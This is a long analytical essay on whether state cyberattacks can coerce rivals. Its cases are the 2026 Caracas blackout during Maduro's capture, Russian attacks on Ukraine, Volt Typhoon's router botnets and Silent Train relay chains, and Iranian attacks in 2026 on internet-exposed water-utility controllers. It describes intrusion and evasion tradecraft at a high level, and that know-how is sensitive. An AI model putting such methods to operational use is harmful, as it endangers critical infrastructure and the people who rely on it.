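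In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for the approaching forces. Neither said hackers had cut the power, and Trump later attributed the blackout to a "discombobulator".

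Unnamed officials went further, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. They told the New York Times that American hackers had turned off the power and been able to restore it within minutes, and that cyberattacks had also interfered with air defence radar. The newspaper reported that most residents lost power only briefly, but that some neighbourhoods near the base where the Americans captured Maduro were without it for up to 36 hours.

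Experts interviewed for Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* thought the pattern of the outage pointed to hacking. The power failed only in selected areas around the operation, and videos showed the lights going out at once, without the flicker of an ordinary rolling blackout. Several substations were working again within two hours, which Gary Barlet, a former cyber operations officer in the US Air Force, said would not have happened if the Americans had bombed them.

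But someone had attacked at least three substations with ordinary weapons. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, wrecked equipment, oil leaks and fires. Airwars, a group that monitors harm to civilians, confirmed the locations and said the attackers had used heavy weapons and explosives. Grid and military specialists who saw the footage told CyberScoop that this damage alone could account for the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security company, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need hackers. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose colleagues were in the country, said there was never a widespread blackout. She also said that power returned within minutes in very few places, and that the areas without it were dark for a couple of hours.

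The two sets of evidence are compatible if hackers briefly switched off some areas while gunfire or missiles disabled others for longer. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that the Americans might have used hacking first, so that more of their missiles would get through. This is probably the best guess, but the case for hacking is weaker than the early headlines implied. Power can return quickly after physical damage if operators can route it around the broken substation. Spies or Venezuelan accomplices could also have flipped switches by hand, as the former White House cyber official J. Michael Daniel told Axios. The only direct evidence of hacking is the word of unnamed officials. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos doubts that the public will ever know, partly because Venezuela's power company may not have the data to determine the cause.

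### What other states could learn from it

RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank, argues that this uncertainty has strategic consequences of its own. Several sources of doubt lie on top of one another. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, and 70 to 80 per cent of the country's electricity came from a single dam, so it is hard to tell sabotage from a breakdown. Jamming aircraft and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power equipment, could have had some of the same effects as hacking. Nobody outside Venezuela knows what state its air defences were in, so nobody can judge how much skill it took to get past them. Hurel also contrasts Trump's hints with the silence of Cyber Command. (Cyber Command did tell Axios that it was "proud to support" the operation, but gave no details.)

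This vagueness would be useful to the United States if its hackers did break into the grid, because Venezuela's engineers do not know which systems to rebuild, or whether any need it. Hurel notes that access to the country's networks would be valuable after the raid for watching the remaining government and its negotiations over oil. A large cyberattack, Hurel adds, would have put that access at risk. The United States may have advertised a result while hiding the method, much as it did with stealth aircraft.

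The same vagueness makes the blackout a weak signal. Suppose another government thought there was a 60 per cent chance that American hackers could black out parts of a capital city. If they could, Trump might make a remark like this after a raid 80 per cent of the time. If they could not, and bombs had cut the power, he might still make it 60 per cent of the time. After hearing the remark, the other government should raise its estimate only to about 67 per cent. The figures are invented, but any evidence that bombing could explain almost as well should change the estimate only slightly.

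The Caracas blackout also reveals little about American access to better-defended grids. Montgomery called the city's grid "an easy cyber target", and described it as old, poorly defended and of a kind that Americans had worked on before in other countries. A Chinese or Russian planner could not infer from the blackout that American hackers were inside the grid in Shanghai or Moscow. The planner could learn more about American resolve, since the president was happy to take credit for turning off a capital's lights. Hurel expects China and Russia to study how the Americans combined hacking with other weapons.

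Venezuela had already shown that a reputation for causing blackouts may give a state little leverage. When most of the country lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, though most experts blamed a fire and years of neglect. The United States got the credit for an attack it had probably not made, but Maduro stayed in power for nearly seven more years, until American forces captured him. Three days after the raid, Trump announced that Venezuela would hand over up to 50 million barrels of oil, while the state oil company said that talks were still going on. Any concession Venezuela had made by then is much easier to explain by the capture of its president than by a few hours without power.

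### Is the harm just too small?

If a state can prove its capability by using it and still gains nothing, secrecy may not be the main problem. Cyberattacks may fail to coerce because they do little damage, which the victim soon repairs. The 2015 blackout affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population and about 0.015 per cent of the country's daily electricity use. It happened just before Christmas, and a government adviser told Maschmeyer that the economic disruption was minimal. Only a few local news outlets covered it, none of them on the front page. A threat to repeat the attack would have put little pressure on Ukraine, even if Ukraine had fully believed it.

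The best-known figures come from a 2019 Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, who used a dataset of 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Each entry is a campaign with a foreign policy purpose or effect, and may include thousands of separate incidents. They sorted the campaigns into disruption (such as knocking a website offline), espionage, and degradation (damaging or destroying part of a target's networks). Only 11 of the 272, or 4 per cent, seem to have produced even a temporary political concession. In all 11 cases the state also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, and most involved long American efforts to counter foreign spying, usually by China or Russia.

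The figure is easy to misuse. Much of the dataset is espionage, and spies who steal documents do not usually ask for a concession. Only about 40 of the operations were degradation campaigns. Even if all 11 concessions had come from those 40, which is unlikely, the success rate would be just over a quarter. The researchers had not finalised the dataset, and it leaves out operations that stayed secret and concessions that governments made quietly. Because other pressures were present in all 11 cases, nobody can tell how much the hacking added. The dataset also counts operations, so a threat that succeeded without an attack would not appear in it.

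Some of the same research supports the idea that harm matters. Valeriano (2018), in *Cyber Strategy*, reports that disruption, espionage and degradation all usually fail to produce concessions. But according to a passage from the book of that name, quoted in Comment Central, only the costlier and more complex degradation attacks tend to succeed. That is what one would expect if attacks usually fail because they do too little harm. However, those attacks are also the hardest to fake, which makes them better proof of capability, so the pattern fits the secrecy explanation about equally well.

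NotPetya is a test case with much greater harm. Sandworm released it in June 2017 through a software update for a Ukrainian accounting program. By one expert's estimate it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and it reduced the country's economic output that year by about 0.5 per cent. Ukraine did not change its policies. Russia had again made no demand, and had disguised the attack as a criminal one with a fake ransom note.

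In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Wilde (2024) goes further and argues that Russia's attacks on civilian infrastructure backfired. They won no discernible political or military advantage, stiffened Ukrainian resolve and encouraged Western countries to send help. Wilde compares them with the bombing of cities. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians", because bombing tends to anger people more than it frightens them. Another study found that air attacks on electrical grids could even set back the attacker's wider aims. Surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel found that cyberattacks on civilian services also provoked more anger than anxiety, and did not reduce voters' trust in the state's ability to protect them.

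The bombing of cities was open and did great harm, so Wilde's comparison is a problem for the small-harm explanation too. Ukraine is a more direct comparison, because Russia has attacked its grid with both hackers and missiles. The missile strikes of October 2022 were open and far more severe than any cyberattack. They cut off power to millions of people, but Ukraine fought on. Neither better proof nor greater harm seems to have been enough to win a demand as large as giving up independence or territory. It is still unclear whether a demonstrated cyber threat could win something smaller, such as a delay in new sanctions, because none of these attacks came with a demand of that size.

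Secrecy also helps to explain why the harm is small. Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a three-way trade-off between speed, the intensity of the damage, and control over it. To do more damage they need deeper or wider access, which makes discovery more likely unless they move slowly. Sandworm prepared NotPetya in about six months and caused enormous damage, but the program spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. The group's next program, BadRabbit, used largely the same code with more control over how it spread. It took twelve months and affected only about 200 targets. An intruder that did not have to hide could presumably do more harm with less trouble, so limited harm and secrecy are not entirely separate explanations.

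The trade-off is hard to test because Maschmeyer says it applies at a given level of skill. Sandworm prepared its 2022 attack much faster than the earlier ones, but this counted as learning rather than as evidence against the theory. The general point about hiding is still plausible, and the failures of 2015 and 2016 support it.

### Shaping and signalling

Even if blackouts persuade nobody, a state might still want them for their direct effects. In *The Hacker and the State* (2020), Buchanan uses poker to distinguish signalling from shaping. A player signals by hinting at their cards so that the opponent plays differently, and shapes by changing the game itself, for example by stealing one of the opponent's cards. Buchanan argues that hacking is much better suited to shaping. Shaping does not require the victim to know who did it, what they want or what else they could do, so secrecy is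 no obstacle and often helps.

Stuxnet was an attempt at shaping, and the Caracas blackout probably was too. Darkness and disabled radar would have helped the raiders whether or not Maduro's guards learned the cause. CyberScoop reports that, in its doctrine, the Pentagon increasingly treats cyber operations as a way to prepare a battlefield rather than as weapons that work alone. Even so, Hurel doubts that the blackout was decisive. The raid depended on getting past the air defences, and the Americans could have jammed or bombed those without cutting the city's power.

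The record in Ukraine suggests that shaping is difficult too. War on the Rocks' *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* describes a study of the fighting before 2022 that found no significant correlation, in either direction, between cyber and military operations. The most ambitious attempt came at the start of the full-scale invasion, when malware that had probably taken over a year to prepare disabled satellite modems across Europe, including some used by Ukraine's army. Ukraine's security services later said that its troops had switched to other channels and that military operations were unaffected. Thousands of customers in other countries lost their connections. This is consistent with Buchanan's claim that hackers shape events better than they signal, but it is a reason to expect limited results from both.

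A state may also have to choose between spying on a rival and demonstrating a capability, because both often depend on the same access. In December 2023 Sandworm used its long-held access to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, to knock out service for millions of customers. The head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service said the attack had destroyed "the core of the network", but Kyivstar restored service within days. Wilde calls the effect largely symbolic and thinks it is unclear whether the attack did anything for Russia's war effort beyond making the country's military intelligence agency look active.

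## Volt Typhoon: Chinese intrusions that were exposed, removed and rebuilt

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into the utility in Littleton, is not publicly known to have turned off anyone's power. But governments and companies have caught it repeatedly since 2023, and researchers were still reporting new activity in October 2026, so its record is the best available test of whether discovery ends an intruder's access. Discovery ended the group's access at Littleton. The wider campaign lost machines and methods, but replaced some within months and others within minutes.

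### The exposure of May 2023

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for a European database of cyberattacks, dates Volt Typhoon's first intrusions to mid-2021. The targets were on the American mainland and Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft published a technical report on the group, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint advisory. Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By late January 2024, officials sounded surer, warning Congress that the campaign showed a new Chinese willingness to shut down American infrastructure and cause panic, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024).

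The group's intrusions probably began before mid-2021. In February 2024, American and allied agencies issued another joint advisory, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre republished as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. It reported signs that the group had kept footholds in some victims' office networks for at least five years.

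The five-year figure describes the footholds that lasted longest, not the typical ones, so it doesn't show that persistence (the P in Axelrod and Iliev's model) was very high. Suppose the group began with 200 footholds. If each had a 50 per cent chance of surviving any given year, about six would be left after five years. If the chance was 80 per cent, about 65 would be left. Either number is consistent with the advisory's word "some".

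The group seems to have initially lost few of these footholds after it was exposed in May 2023. Based on SecurityWeek's figure of 300 days, the hackers got into Littleton's utility in early 2023, before Microsoft's report. They were still there in November, six months after Microsoft and five governments had described the campaign in public. Their access ended because the FBI phoned the utility. A general warning that Chinese hackers are inside American utilities leaves each utility to work out whether it is one of them, and many don't have the staff to look. A state making a threat can therefore let its rival know about a campaign in general without losing most of its footholds.

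### The router takedown

Volt Typhoon's relay machines formed the KV *botnet*, a group of hijacked devices controlled remotely. The Washington Times (2026) describes it as mostly Cisco and NetGear routers, many so old that the manufacturers had stopped issuing security fixes. With a court's permission, the FBI removed the hackers' software from the American routers. The work began in December 2023 and the government announced it at the end of January 2024, so accounts of the operation differ on which year it took place.

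Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), a report by the American telecommunications company whose researchers helped to track the botnet, calls the takedown a "major blow" to the group. How long the group took to recover depends on which part of its equipment one looks at:

- A sister network, which searched the internet for possible targets, fell silent for about fifteen days after Lumen exposed the botnet in December 2023, according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*. It later grew to more than 1,500 devices, while the main network stayed mostly dead, as The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers* relates.
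- The group quickly set up new servers after the takedown, but the security company SecurityScorecard saw no traffic moving across them until September 2024, about eight months later.
- A replacement for the whole system, which Lumen calls Silent Train, was already running before the FBI acted.

Ryan Sherstobitoff of SecurityScorecard concluded that Volt Typhoon "digs in even deeper when exposed", while other groups vanish. Its eight months of quiet could suggest that the takedown hurt it, but by then it had somewhere else to send its traffic.

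Hijacked routers are easy to replace because routers are so common. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries warned that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups were still hiding behind such devices. The agencies called this a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to work across the internet, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

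### Silent Train

Lumen published its findings on Silent Train on 28 October 2026, after watching it for three years. Volt Typhoon hijacks several devices and links them in a chain to get into one target, then cleans up and discards the chain. If it wants to return to the same target, it builds another. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Michael Horka, who led the research, said the group could do this in under two minutes and that a session lasted about four hours on average. Horka also said that "there isn't one network to take down".

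Lumen's researchers first saw steady activity on Silent Train in November 2023, shortly before the takedown, and Volt Typhoon came to rely on it more heavily afterwards. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, suggests that the group built the network in response to the takedown, but Lumen's dates do not support this. The public exposure in May 2023 may have prompted the move to Silent Train, or the group may have been planning to retire its old routers anyway. In either case, it had a substitute ready before it lost the original network, and Green and Long would expect a state to mind exposure least in that position.

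The design also addresses the weakness Lindsay described in shared relay networks, because a chain that serves a single target leads investigators only to that target.

It did not hide the group completely, however, and Lumen notified hundreds of victims over the three years. Some ran water, energy, rail or shipping systems. Others were telephone companies, defence contractors, government bodies, satellite firms and universities with military ties. DiMolfetta's sources say Department of Energy facilities were also among the victims.

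Lumen's warnings led to investigations that uncovered at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth, all in systems for managing many devices or networks from one place. Including the probable fifth, that is about one every seven months over three years, counting only those that were noticed. The group was evidently willing to use up zero-days.

| Exposure | What the hackers lost | What they kept or regained | Time to recover |
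|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Five Eyes disclosures, May 2023 | The secrecy of the campaign and of some methods | Footholds that nobody had yet found, including Littleton's | None needed |
| The FBI's call to Littleton, November 2023 | One foothold, and much of the value of what they had learned about the network | Footholds elsewhere | No reported return to Littleton |
| Lumen's botnet report and the FBI takedown, winter of 2023–24 | Most of the KV botnet | The sister network, new servers and Silent Train | 15 days, about 8 months, and none |
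| Lumen's warnings to victims, 2023–26 | At least four zero-days and an unknown number of footholds | The ability to build new chains | Under two minutes for a chain, unknown for a foothold |

The two-minute figure is the time needed to replace the route to a target, not to regain access to the target itself. The time Volt Typhoon needs to get back into a utility that has removed it matters most for a threat, but nobody has published a comparable figure for that.

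Many victims also can't tell what the group leaves behind. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, reports that the hackers often stay for only a few hours or minutes and then erase their tracks. Horka has seen them take credentials that could give them long-term access, as well as documents on military operations and the layout of networks. In such cases the foothold may be little more than a working password and knowledge of the network's layout. This leaves the victim less to find, but a routine password change can make the stolen password useless even if the victim never learns of the theft. The information about the layout remains useful until the victim rearranges the network.

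### A different group in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two Chinese hacking platforms used against American infrastructure. The department named the group responsible as QTFY, which is distinct from Volt Typhoon and whose members worked for a company called Nanjing Xinjiuwei. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

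According to Greig's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (2026), the company sold its services mainly to China's Ministry of State Security and army. Greig lists the 2024 action against Volt Typhoon's botnet as a separate operation. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* attributes Volt Typhoon's campaign to military hackers, so the group may have been one of the company's customers, but that is a guess.

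The August operation is still a useful comparison. Both platforms stopped working at once because their makers had written the seized domains into the software. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes the supplier as a chokepoint, where a single takedown weakens several groups' campaigns. Renting shared equipment saves hackers work, but they can lose all the equipment in a morning. With Silent Train, Volt Typhoon did the work of building everything afresh and left the FBI nothing similar to seize.

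It is not yet clear how long the customers will need to find another supplier. The FBI had also been investigating QTFY's equipment since 2018, but being discovered did not stop the group from attacking the Senate in 2026.

### What neither side can know

Horka warned that Lumen's observations do not cover everything Volt Typhoon does, and nobody outside the group knows how many victims the researchers missed. It is also unclear how many of the hundreds of victims they warned found and removed the intruder. Even the American government may not know. CSIS reported in May 2026 that the United States could not confidently say it had removed Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, from the American telephone companies it broke into, two years after the group was discovered.

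A larger gap in the evidence is whether China could use the access to damage anything. The five-year footholds described in the February 2024 advisory were in IT networks, the ordinary computers an organisation uses for its business. To cut off power or water, an intruder usually has to get from there to the control systems and understand them, and Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attacks showed how much work that takes. At Littleton, the hackers had collected data on the control systems, which suggests an interest in doing so but does not show that they could have caused a blackout.

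Zetter points out that officials spent years calling the group extremely sophisticated while publishing little evidence for this. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, included the group in what he called "the defining threat of our generation". Lumen's report supports the claim that the group is skilled at hiding, but it contains much less about sabotage.

China also faces uncertainty, because defenders keep secrets too. Lumen watched Silent Train for three years before publishing, and the investigators in Littleton also waited. Investigators who reveal that they are watching a foothold can no longer learn from it, much as intruders who reveal a foothold can no longer use it. A Chinese commander who counts 200 working footholds therefore cannot tell how many the Americans have already found and would close in the first hours of a war. That gives China a reason to hold more footholds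 than it needs, and perhaps to doubt its own threats.

### Half a day in Geneva

In December 2024, during the last weeks of the Biden administration, American and Chinese officials met secretly in Geneva for half a day. CPO Magazine reported that Nate Fick, the American ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, led the US delegation. The Chinese side included Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the foreign ministry. The Wall Street Journal revealed the meeting in April 2025, citing unnamed current and former American officials, and the other accounts draw on its story.

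Wang reportedly indicated that the hacking of American infrastructure resulted from US military support for Taiwan. Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* quotes the Journal's caveat that neither Wang nor any colleague directly said China was responsible. A former official who knew about the meeting called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as "a tacit admission and a warning to the U.S. about Taiwan". *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) gives the full passage, while the Taiwan News version omits "most", which makes the delegation sound unanimous.

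The Americans had several reasons to interpret the remarks as an admission. Chinese officials normally denied involvement, blaming Volt Typhoon on a criminal gang or accusing the United States of having too much imagination, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. This time an official offered American policy on Taiwan as a motive, which would make little sense if criminals were responsible. In WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025), Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, argued that an official would probably acknowledge the intrusions, even in private, only on orders from the top of Xi Jinping's government.

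The Biden officials heard a warning because Wang had linked the hacking to US support for Taiwan, which the United States could change. If that support had caused the intrusions, more of it might bring more intrusions or lead China to use them. The timing may also have helped, because the incoming Trump team, which would set Taiwan policy for the next four years, received a briefing on the meeting.

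Wang may still have been misunderstood. He could have meant that Washington was making accusations because of the dispute over Taiwan, which is an ordinary Chinese complaint and admits nothing. The difference between "you accuse us because of Taiwan" and "this happened because of Taiwan" is small enough to have been lost in interpretation, or when an official described the conversation to a reporter months later. But most of the Americans in the room reportedly came away with the same impression, and they were used to hearing the ordinary complaint.

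China's foreign ministry rejected the Journal's story as a "distortion of facts", according to a Global Times headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article. The ministry could be expected to deny the story publicly whether or not Wang had delivered a private threat. Like President Trump's denial of the 2019 leak, this denial weakens any commitment to carry out the threat.

### When the victim finds the proof

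If Wang did mean to threaten, Beijing had avoided part of the secrecy-signalling dilemma. Microsoft, the FBI and the victims had already found the intrusions, examined them and blamed China for them, so Wang only had to suggest what they were for.

A target has much less reason to doubt intrusions found by its own engineers than a demonstration by the sender. It will suspect that a demonstration is a bluff or that the sender has picked the one system it could get into. The sender also gives up no further access to make the threat, because it has already lost the footholds that the target found.

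As with a surrendered exploit, though, the threat now depends on footholds that the target has not found, and the target has to estimate their number from the ones it has found. The same discovery can suggest a weak threat or a serious one, depending on how thorough the target thinks its searches are. Suppose American investigators have found 200 footholds. If they believe their searches catch nine out of ten, they will expect about 22 more. If they believe they catch only one in four, they will expect 600 more.

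This sort of threat therefore works best against a country that can find some intruders but cannot be confident it has found them all. The United States seems to fit that description closely, because it has security companies that can trace Volt Typhoon through chains of hijacked routers but also thousands of small utilities that would never notice it. Adam Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, says the government itself has poor visibility into Chinese activity.

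When Lumen published its findings in October 2026, it helped potential victims protect themselves, but it also gave fresh evidence that Chinese hackers were still getting in after three years of exposure. Each disclosure removes some of their access but makes it easier to believe that they still have access elsewhere. Silence would leave Beijing with less proof to point to, but it would probably be worse for the United States, since utilities cannot defend themselves against intrusions nobody has told them about.

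The arrangement has limits as a way of making threats. China could not choose which intrusions the Americans found, or when, and a state that wants to send a warning in a particular crisis cannot rely on its rival's investigators to find one in time. The discoveries also reveal more about capability than about resolve. China lost its footholds because the Americans caught it, not as a deliberate sacrifice of the kind Neuman and Poznansky propose, so the loss does not show how much it would risk over Taiwan. The years of work it put into the campaign are better evidence that it takes the matter seriously, but it might have done the same work purely to prepare for a war it hoped to avoid.

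For the reasons given above, the discoveries also did not show how much harm the hidden access could do. An American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to consider outcomes ranging from a few local outages to a long national emergency. A president who fears the worst may be more cautious than one who remembers how quickly Ukraine restored its power.

It is not known whether the warning worked. Wang reportedly set no deadline and named no specific concession, so it is hard to say what compliance would look like. A threat to disrupt American infrastructure in a war over Taiwan would be properly tested only if such a war were close.

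### War, spying or warning

Volt Typhoon's behaviour suggests that China did not break into American networks to send a warning, even though the Americans received one. Horka said the group's effort went "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace", rather than to reaching its targets. The group discarded its relays after every use and wiped the evidence, which a state that wanted its rival to find the access would not do. Obama's officials, by contrast, planted code that they meant Russia to find.

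The choice of victims fits preparation for war. Hawaii, California and Texas, which came up most often in Lumen's tracking, all have military bases, communications and supply networks that the United States would need to fight in the Pacific. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), by Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon, places the intrusions in a longer history of Chinese military thought. Since the late 1990s, the Chinese army has built its modernisation around information networks so that it could defeat a "strong enemy", meaning the United States. An army that expects information systems to decide a war would want to get inside its enemy's systems secretly before the war began, which matches what Gartzke and Lindsay call "winning" rather than "warning".

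Spying explains some of the intrusions too. Haugh's view that the access had no intelligence value is persuasive for a small-town utility but much less so for defence contractors, satellite companies and government agencies. Bamber and Shelley's database records the campaign as data theft and the hijacking of systems. Horka, who has seen the group taking military documents, thinks it is doing both.

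These purposes are compatible, because the same stolen password can be used for espionage this year and sabotage later. China most likely built the access for war and espionage, lost the campaign's secrecy in 2023, and then, in Geneva, made some use of the publicity. Stuxnet also gave its creators a reputation they had not sought, but Chinese officials seem to have gone further by connecting theirs to a dispute.

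Littleton fits this account less well, because a small town was an odd place to spend most of a year if the hackers wanted only to slow down the American military. It may have been practice, or an easy target with an unpatched firewall. But many small outages could also lead voters to put pressure on a president, which is closer to coercion than to military sabotage. Federal officials had this possibility in mind when they warned Congress about panic.

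### Why American countermeasures have not changed China's behaviour

In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The Cyber Gap*, in which Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American efforts at deterrence have not changed what China does. They accept that American cyber operations have disrupted individual campaigns but find that the operations have not meaningfully reduced China's capacity to run new ones. Lumen's findings, published the following month, support them on the last point.

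They attribute this to China's large and patient hacking apparatus and to the United States leaving its networks easy to get into. They blame the weak US defences on badly secured hardware and software, years of underinvestment in infrastructure, and government policy that keeps changing. In those conditions, a takedown deprives China of some routers and delays it briefly, but other potential victims remain just as exposed.

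A single takedown can have only a temporary effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each year hackers break into 60 new networks and defenders remove them from 30 per cent of the networks they hold. The total will settle at 200, where the hackers lose 60 networks a year and gain 60. An operation that removes them from half of those networks leaves 100, but the total climbs back to 130 after one year and 151 after two. If defenders instead learned to clear 60 per cent every year, the total would fall towards 100 and stay there.

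Ferren and colleagues broadly follow this logic in their recommendations. They want sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure, legal liability for firms that sell insecure products, and more information from large technology companies about intrusions. They also want federal agencies to regain the staff they have lost. They still recommend offensive operations and takedowns, which Segal describes as a way to gain time for the other reforms. They concede that these measures would not keep China out altogether. They aim to make intrusions require more resources and to stop one break-in from spreading to thousands of other victims, so that Beijing has less leverage over American decisions.

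Ferren argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that offensive cyber operations cannot stop or even substantially diminish China's campaigns. While the Trump administration promised more such operations, it cut the budget and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American utilities defend themselves, and rolled back security requirements for infrastructure operators. Gartzke and Lindsay's version of the dilemma assumes that a target will hurry to remove an intruder once it has proof. The United States had proof in 2023 but then weakened some of the institutions that would have acted on it.

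Segal adds that Trump has muddled the deterrent message. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had told Xi each country was hacking the other and had called it "a double-edged sword". Segal thinks treating the two countries' conduct as equivalent undermines any demand that China stop. Trump's remarks may have had some value as a threat, since he also claimed that the Americans were doing things in Chinese networks that Beijing did not know about. But he could have said this even if it were false, and he attached no condition to it.

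The evidence does not show that American deterrence has failed altogether. Ferren and colleagues judge deterrence by whether China has stopped breaking in, and China has not. But no public evidence shows China using Volt Typhoon's access to damage American infrastructure, the outcome the United States most wants to prevent. Fear of retaliation may be part of the reason, but the absence of a war over Taiwan explains it just as well, since the hackers are supposed to act during such a war. Intrusions are also harder to deter than an attack, because China can expect the penalty for a quiet break-in to be small. So far the United States has mostly seized domains, cleaned routers and made public accusations, and China has been able to absorb these penalties.

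## Iran's 2026 attacks on water and power: when the target does not fix the flaw

The secrecy-signalling dilemma depends on targets fixing the weaknesses they learn about, as the utility in Littleton did. Many American water utilities had not fixed theirs by the summer of 2026, although government agencies had been warning since 2023 that Iranian hackers were attacking similar equipment.

The attacks targeted programmable logic controllers, small computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. If an owner connects one to the internet with a default password or no password, an intruder can get in without a zero-day or a hidden foothold.

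### A claim in June and attacks in July

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026. In June, an Iran-linked group called Handala said it had access to American water systems but had held back as a "warning" to Washington, according to Dawn. This is the kind of threat that the dilemma implies will fail. As proof, Iranian state media displayed what looked like a customer's bill, which is poor evidence that the group could turn off the water (Ferris, *Iran-linked group claims it hacked CA water utility serving the Central Valley*, 2026). The utility, Cal Water, said a preliminary scan had found no sign of compromise (quoted in RedState, *Iranian Hackers Take Credit for Cyber Attack*, 2026).

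The next month, hackers attacked without first proving that they could. On 26 and 27 July they hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, targeting the controls of pumps, wells and water towers rather than office networks, according to TechRadar. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* put the number of affected states at a dozen or more. According to CPO Magazine, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted over 100 targeted systems that were exposed to the internet, commonly because someone had connected a controller directly to a cellular modem.

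One Minnesota town's water plant shut down, but its water tower kept the taps running (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and others switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). In the worst case, in Georgia, the attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, which lowered water pressure and raised the risk of contamination. Musheno (2026) rated the severity of each known attack for CSIS in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Georgia attack was rated "medium" and all the others lower.

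Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The public learned of it only on 22 August, when the Telegraph reported it. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* describes the site as one of dozens of small plants that help out when demand is high or the wind drops. A government source called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

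In early September, NBC reported that Iranian hackers had recently tried to attack American energy, water and communications systems. Segal and Ferren (2026), in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, describe this as an expansion of the campaign to electricity and telecoms. The attempts failed, according to the summary of the NBC story in Financial News' *Iran Attempted Cyberattacks on U.S. Mainland Energy, Water and Communications Facilities* (2026), but Segal and Ferren do not mention this.

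### How good the attribution is

The evidence against Iran varies a good deal from one incident to the next.

| Incident | Who blames Iran | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of American controllers from March | Seven US agencies, in public | Strong |
| Water systems, July | Intelligence agencies, through unnamed officials, and the hackers themselves | Fairly strong |
| British power plant, July | Newspapers, but not the British government | Weak to moderate |
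| Preparations against Siemens controllers, August | A former FBI analyst | Weak |
| Failed attempts on energy and communications, reported in September | Four unnamed sources | Moderate at best |
| Phone outage in Texas, 7 September | Only the hackers | Probably false |

The strong case for blaming Iran rests on *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI, CISA and other agencies issued on 7 April and updated on 22 July. In it, the agencies blame an Iranian-affiliated group for disrupting controllers in water, energy and local government, but the advisory predates the Minnesota attacks and does not establish who carried them out. According to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026), a memo from the water industry's information-sharing centre was the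 first official document to tie those attacks to Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

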